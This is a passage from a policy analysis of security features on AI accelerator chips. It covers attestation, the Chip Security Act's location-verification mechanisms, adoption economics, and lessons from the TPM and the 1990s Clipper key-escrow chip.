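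The uses closest to accelerator attestation were the least developed. In 2024, 17 years after the memo that anticipated these uses, NSA found that few vendors published the approved values needed to check a computer's start-up record remotely. It knew of no finished product that combined device identity, start-up records and approved values to decide whether a machine may join a network. NSA's own open-source project could report changes but could not make that decision. NSA was also reluctant to require more uses, because some might leave machines unavailable for certain missions.

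Some of the chips also became obsolete during the wait. The Pentagon required version 1.2, but when Microsoft later made its newest operating system depend on the TPM, it required version 2.0, which the TPMs in computers bought under the 2007 memo could not meet. NSA now wants TPMs to move to quantum-resistant encryption, so current chips may become obsolete too. Accelerators age faster than office computers, so a feature included in the hope of later use would have to be put to use within a few years.

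The feature may be used more on accelerators than it was on PCs. Nvidia already publishes the approved values, which PC vendors mostly did not, and supplies a verifier, so an agency could begin checking now. Customers have less reason to leave the feature unused when the supporting software exists.

The little evidence on actual use is mixed. Even if the roughly 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence were all Blackwell chips, they would be about 1% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outsider has checked the 100,000 figure and that Nvidia gives no total to compare it with. Some customers also attest their GPUs without the tool. But the gap between chips that can report and chips known to do so looks very wide, much as it did for the TPM.

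### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, which far outnumber the government's own, and many of their buyers do not want to be checked. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

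The bill is often described as a location-tracking mandate, and early drafts were close to that. A draft that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export. Later drafts are looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the defence bill in June 2026 under which Commerce would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. An exporter could satisfy that in several ways:

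- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements from an American-controlled operator that all its chips are accounted for;
- timing checks between the chip and a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce finds convincing.

The bill uses "attestations" in the older purchasing sense, to mean statements from the operators, so an exporter could comply without adding anything to the chip. Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and by party, so it could accept statements from an American cloud firm with data centres abroad and demand timing checks from a small foreign one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. This is usually enough to identify the country.

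The June text also bars Commerce from reading the act as a mandate for kill switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or as a mandate to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. These clauses restrict only how officials may read the act. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export-control law, so the department might still do more on its own initiative.

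*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the Act's inspections because the text calls them "periodic", which does not mean random. A smuggler who knows the date can have the right number of chips on the shelves that day. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument depends little on it.

### How the act would change the sum

Under a purchasing rule alone, foreign buyers who dislike the feature are part of *r*, because the chipmaker can keep their business by selling them the version without it. An export law requiring the feature takes that version off the foreign market. Some foreign buyers would still leave for Huawei or buy less, but the chipmaker would lose that business whether it made one version or two, so the loss doesn't affect that choice. Foreign buyers also couldn't avoid the feature by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because AMD's exports would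 face the same law.

Suppose that 40% of the 5 million chips go abroad and that American agencies take another 3%. The formula then covers only the 2.85 million chips sold to private buyers at home. If those buyers objected as strongly as before, with *r* at $50, the right side would be $171 million and making two versions would still be cheaper. But American firms have less reason than Chinese ones to fear that Washington can see which country their chips are in. If that reduced *r* to $10, the right side would be $57 million and making one version would be cheaper.

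This works if the feature is in the hardware, but the act points toward a software check. Such a check costs almost nothing per chip, and maintaining a second setting would cost perhaps $5 million a year. Nvidia would therefore leave the check off in the United States if turning it on cost an average of more than $1.75 in lost profit per domestic chip, which would take the loss of fewer than one domestic sale in 10,000. The likely result is the same chip everywhere, with the check running abroad and optional in the United States.

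Nvidia already sets different terms for different customers by requiring Fleet Intelligence only of neoclouds abroad. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool is an open-source program that operators install on their servers, and it also runs on the older Hopper generation, though without attestation. Nvidia therefore doesn't need to make a second chip for these customers. Voltgrid News notes that the company has not announced a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for operators who refuse.

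The act does give some encouragement to wider adoption by default. Commerce would have to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms it recommends and advise Congress on whether export controls could be more flexible for chips that have them. This resembles CNAS's idea of rewarding chipmakers with market access. If a buyer in a restricted country could get a better chip by accepting the check, the feature would increase sales instead of reducing them, and *r* could turn negative.

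Commerce could waive the requirements only if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with the spread of foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because all three conditions must be met, this exception would be much harder to use than those in most purchasing rules.

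The act leaves chips inside the United States to procurement and FedRAMP, but an agency could still benefit from it indirectly. Once Nvidia writes and maintains a location check for export customers, a contracting officer can ask for it at little extra cost, and the agency can no longer justify a waiver by saying the feature is unavailable. But an American company that buys GPUs for its own private data centre falls outside both sets of rules, and such companies own many of the world's accelerators.

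### Where the act stands

The act was not yet law in early December 2026, although on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the defence package. Anonymous sources told Eastland that the act and two related chip bills had changed very little in the negotiations. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to vote on the package, which it has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the alternatives to tracking survived.

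The politics had moved quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the push for tighter controls partly to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. A bill that gained momentum partly from a scandal may get less attention once officials start writing the regulations.

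The deadlines give chipmakers plenty of time. If the president signs the package in late December 2026 and the June text holds, Commerce would report its recommended mechanisms by about July 2027, propose a rule by September and issue the final one by the end of that year. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. The June text uses "may" for that last step, where the 2025 bill used "shall", so chipmakers can't yet tell whether a stronger requirement will come and have little reason to design hardware for it now.

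## When private buyers refuse a required feature

Whether a chipmaker sells one version or two depends largely on *r*, the profit it loses when private buyers dislike a feature. The best-known case of buyers refusing a feature is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in 1993. Officials hoped their own orders would help make it standard, but hardly anyone else wanted it.

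### A telephone with a spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency hurriedly drew up a replacement that the government could unlock, and AT&T agreed to switch. According to *Nervous System*, a column on the history of technology by the consultancy BRG, AT&T agreed on the condition that the scheme become a national standard.

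The government also offered to place orders. In February 1993, FBI director William Sessions (1993) briefed the White House on a plan to buy 9,000 of the boxes for about $1,000 each, roughly half the price of the secure phones agencies already used. A $9 million order and the promise of a standard were enough to get AT&T to recall its original model, which lacked the feature.

The White House announced the chip publicly on 16 April. Its *Public Encryption Management* (1993) told the Attorney General to ask makers of encryption hardware to install the chip, and told the Commerce Department to write a standard that would make it easier for agencies to buy. Officials called the programme voluntary but would not say whether they would restrict stronger encryption by law if it failed.

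The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the steps:

1. The factory put a unique secret key into each chip. The Commerce and Treasury departments each held one part of a copy.
2. During a call, the chip sent a data field containing its serial number and the temporary key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own secret key.
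3. Police with a court order read the serial number, obtained the two parts from the departments, recovered the temporary key and listened to both sides.

Users never had access to the stored copies, so the scheme could not help someone who had lost a key.

In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the design as FIPS 185, in the same series as FIPS 140. Agencies did not have to use it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains that the standard let an agency ask for key escrow in a purchase without formally waiving the existing encryption standard.

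Nearly all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed the escrowed encryption standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them, so they are a poor sample of public opinion. The comments from the 22 industry organisations are more informative. Fifteen of these organisations objected to the secret encryption algorithm, 19 complained that the government had not published details of the escrow system, and four said the standard met no need that users had. Seven federal agencies also complained about the unpublished details.

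### What the orders achieved

AT&T expected to sell 250,000 Clipper phones, according to an article that NetSurfer (1994) reposted to a mailing list. The National Research Council reports that by early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices, some without a Clipper chip. AT&T by then offered four models, two of them without the chip, and sold the Clipper-only model mainly to the government. Its sales literature did not feature the chip, and customers had to know enough to ask about it.

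The FBI seems to have carried out its plan. It bought 9,000 devices "in an attempt to seed the market", according to the book site Skoob's description of *Privacy on the Line*, a history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau. That leaves at most 6,000 devices of any model for everyone else, or 2.4% of the sales AT&T had expected from Clipper alone. Most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's caption to a photograph of the device, Flickr's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

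The price makes these figures harder to interpret. A box that cost over $1,000 and worked only with another such box might have sold badly even without escrow. But AT&T would hardly have reintroduced models without the chip unless it expected some customers to prefer them. The government never required its own agencies to buy Clipper, so this was a test of a seed order, a much weaker measure than a mandate.

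A larger order had more effect on suppliers. The NSA sought 750,000 Fortezza cards for a Pentagon messaging network that was to serve up to 2 million people. The cards plugged into a computer and used the same escrow system. Netscape and Oracle announced that their products would support them. In 1996, the National Research Council could not yet tell whether private buyers would accept the cards.

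In 1994 Blaze discovered a flaw in Clipper's escrow system. He doubts that Clipper would have succeeded even without the flaw, because software could by then encrypt calls and files at almost no extra cost, while Clipper needed a special chip. People who disliked the scheme could also get strong encryption elsewhere. Crypto Museum mentions several public encryption packages that appeared in response, including PGPfone, which encrypted voice calls.

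The government then used export rules to promote key escrow. Companies could sell only weak encryption abroad without a special licence, and the government offered to let them export software with 64-bit keys, up from 40, if the product would not work until an approved agent held a copy of the keys. Companies had a reason to accept only while exporting without escrow was difficult. By the end of the 1990s the government had relaxed the rules, and key escrow had been abandoned. CNAS has proposed much the same bargain for AI chips, with easier exports in return for security features.

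### Whose interest a feature serves

Some customers were happy to pay for key escrow. For years, banks had bought systems that let them recover their own encrypted files. The National Research Council also lists several commercial products with the same function, including Northern Telecom's Entrust, which let a company open an employee's files after the employee left. The buyer or the buyer's employer controlled the spare key in these products, whereas the government controlled it under Clipper.

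The precedents seem to differ in whom the feature serves. Validated encryption and the TPM mainly protect the machine's owner, while Clipper's escrow served the police. This distinction is harder to apply to rented accelerators, because the cloud firm owns the machine and the customer wants the protection, partly against the cloud firm's own staff. The firm accepts this because the customer is paying. For accelerators, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the paying customer wants the feature than whether it protects the machine's owner.

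| Feature | Who mainly wants it | What the same circuit can do for others |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's key escrow | Police | Could have recovered a user's lost key, had users been given access |
| TPM | The computer's owner | Lets a games company refuse a player's modified computer |
| Attestation | Customers who rent accelerators | Gives an export official signed proof of which chip is replying |
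| Location verification | Governments that control exports | Supports a customer's contract on where data stays, or helps an owner trace a stolen chip |
| Operating licence | Whoever issues the licence | Makes a stolen chip useless to the thief |

Attestation and location verification overlap the most, because the same key can sign both a report on the firmware and a timed reply to a distant server. The signature serves whoever sends the challenge and receives the answer, whether that is the customer, Nvidia or the Commerce Department. An operating licence also needs firmware that can stop the chip, and for military systems it conflicts with NSPM-11 if a vendor holds the licence.

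Petrie and colleagues propose a design in which the right to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a group of states. A buyer could inspect the hardware thoroughly and still not know whose interests it would serve, because that depends on who controls the settings.

The two kinds of feature also differ in how many chips must have them before they are useful. An agency benefits from attestation on the first GPU it rents, but Clipper was useful to the police only if suspects had the phones. The article that NetSurfer reposted assumed that police tapped one phone in 100,000. At that rate, they would make two or three taps a year among 250,000 Clipper phones, and one every six or seven years among the boxes AT&T sold, which numbered at most 15,000. Suspects might buy encrypted phones more often than other people, or avoid one that the government had said it could unlock.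 Tracking chips to catch smugglers also works only if the smuggled chips have the feature, so it would need to be close to standard on all chips.

### What private customers already want

Confidential computing grew out of customers' demand for security. Google's Private AI Compute and Apple's Private Cloud Compute both process personal requests on servers that attest to their software. Probably few users of these services have heard of attestation, but the companies use it to back up a promise of privacy. Both companies run the services largely on chips they designed themselves.

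AI developers have a more direct reason to want stronger security, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. CNAS reports that leading developers have called for stronger physical security and confidential computing, mainly to protect their models and algorithms. According to Petrie and colleagues, Amazon has been working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

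Petrie and colleagues also describe "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only on approved devices that never release its weights. A developer could then place its model in someone else's data centre without handing over the weights. The data centre's owner accepts the restriction, which serves the developer, to get the model. Private buyers may therefore tolerate a feature that serves a third party if they get something in return, which Clipper did not offer.

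Regulated companies, at which Google Cloud is aiming its TPU 8tx, are the third likely group of customers.

There is much less evidence on how often customers use these features. Nvidia's figure for Fleet Intelligence is a poor guide because it counts every chip the tool monitors. The companies do not appear to publish the share of their AI work that runs in confidential mode. Nvidia and AMD would be unlikely to build protection into whole racks unless they expected customers to ask for it, so their investment is an indirect sign of demand. But some of those customers are governments, and suppliers can misjudge a market, as AT&T did.

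### Objections from Nvidia and from abroad

Nvidia has mostly supported features that customers control and publicly opposed those that outsiders control. It sells attestation to customers who want to check their own machines, rejects kill switches, and first offered its location software as an option that the customer controlled. In November 2026 it departed from that position by deciding to require the software for neoclouds outside the United States. It is too early to know whether any of them will buy other chips instead.

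Chinese officials questioned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors in its chips, and Nvidia denied there were any. A government has good reason to worry about a foreign supplier's firmware, and the bills then before Congress made that worry more plausible. But Beijing also wanted companies to switch to domestic chips, so its complaints are weak evidence of what those companies would choose for themselves. If IDC's count is right, Chinese customers were still buying Nvidia's accelerators in large numbers in the first half of 2026.

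Other countries worry more generally about dependence. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on AI models push countries without their own computing towards foreign cloud firms. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Yet he supports attestation on chips if an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees it. Gomes does not speak for buyers, but his paper shows that someone can distrust American control of a check without objecting to the check itself.

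Clipper met the same difficulty abroad. The National Research Council thought foreign governments highly unlikely to buy it for secure communications, because the U.S. government had openly announced that it could access those communications. Governed accelerators have an advantage over Clipper because free software can't replace a GPU. Foreign buyers would need another company's chip, which may be slower or hard to get. This could keep sales up even among buyers who resent the feature, though they would have a reason to switch once a good substitute exists.

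### Open designs and chips that only report

The strongest answer that supporters of governed chips have to the comparison with Clipper concerns secrecy. Clipper's algorithm had to stay secret because, as NIST argued, anyone could otherwise have built a compatible device without the escrow. The government let a few cleared experts examine the algorithm, and they found no quick way to break it in the time they had, but this did little to satisfy critics who could not check for themselves. Attestation requires secret keys but not a secret design, so outsiders can examine everything except the keys.

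Petrie and colleagues would make their design open source. They would also keep the tamper-response circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This precaution is useful because one version of the response would permanently disable the chip. They accept that buyers would also need to trust the factories, and they would want the supply chain monitored in a way that satisfies everyone involved.

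Publishing the design helps less if the chip needs regular firmware updates to keep running, because buyers then have to examine every update as well as the original design. They also need to be able to refuse updates they object to, but refusing them would eventually stop the chip from working.

The other reply is that a chip can report information without giving anyone control over it. CNAS describes a location check that would confirm which country a chip is in without disclosing its precise position or what it is computing. Clipper would have disclosed far more, since it gave police the content of private calls. But Clipper didn't let anyone switch off a phone remotely either, and buyers still objected to what outsiders could learn from it. A promise that a chip only reports will therefore not satisfy a customer who objects to who receives the reports.

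Buyers may also doubt that a reporting feature will remain only a reporting feature. After NIST proposed the Clipper standard in July 1993, five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked for a guarantee that it was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied in February 1994 that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose a law to ban other encryption. The administration never imposed a domestic ban, but within two years it was using export rules to promote key escrow.

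The Chip Security Act's clause against kill switches is a similar assurance, but a later Congress could repeal it. A chipmaker could give a firmer assurance by leaving out any circuit that lets firmware stop the chip. It would then lose the ability to add enforcement later, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues want the hardware.
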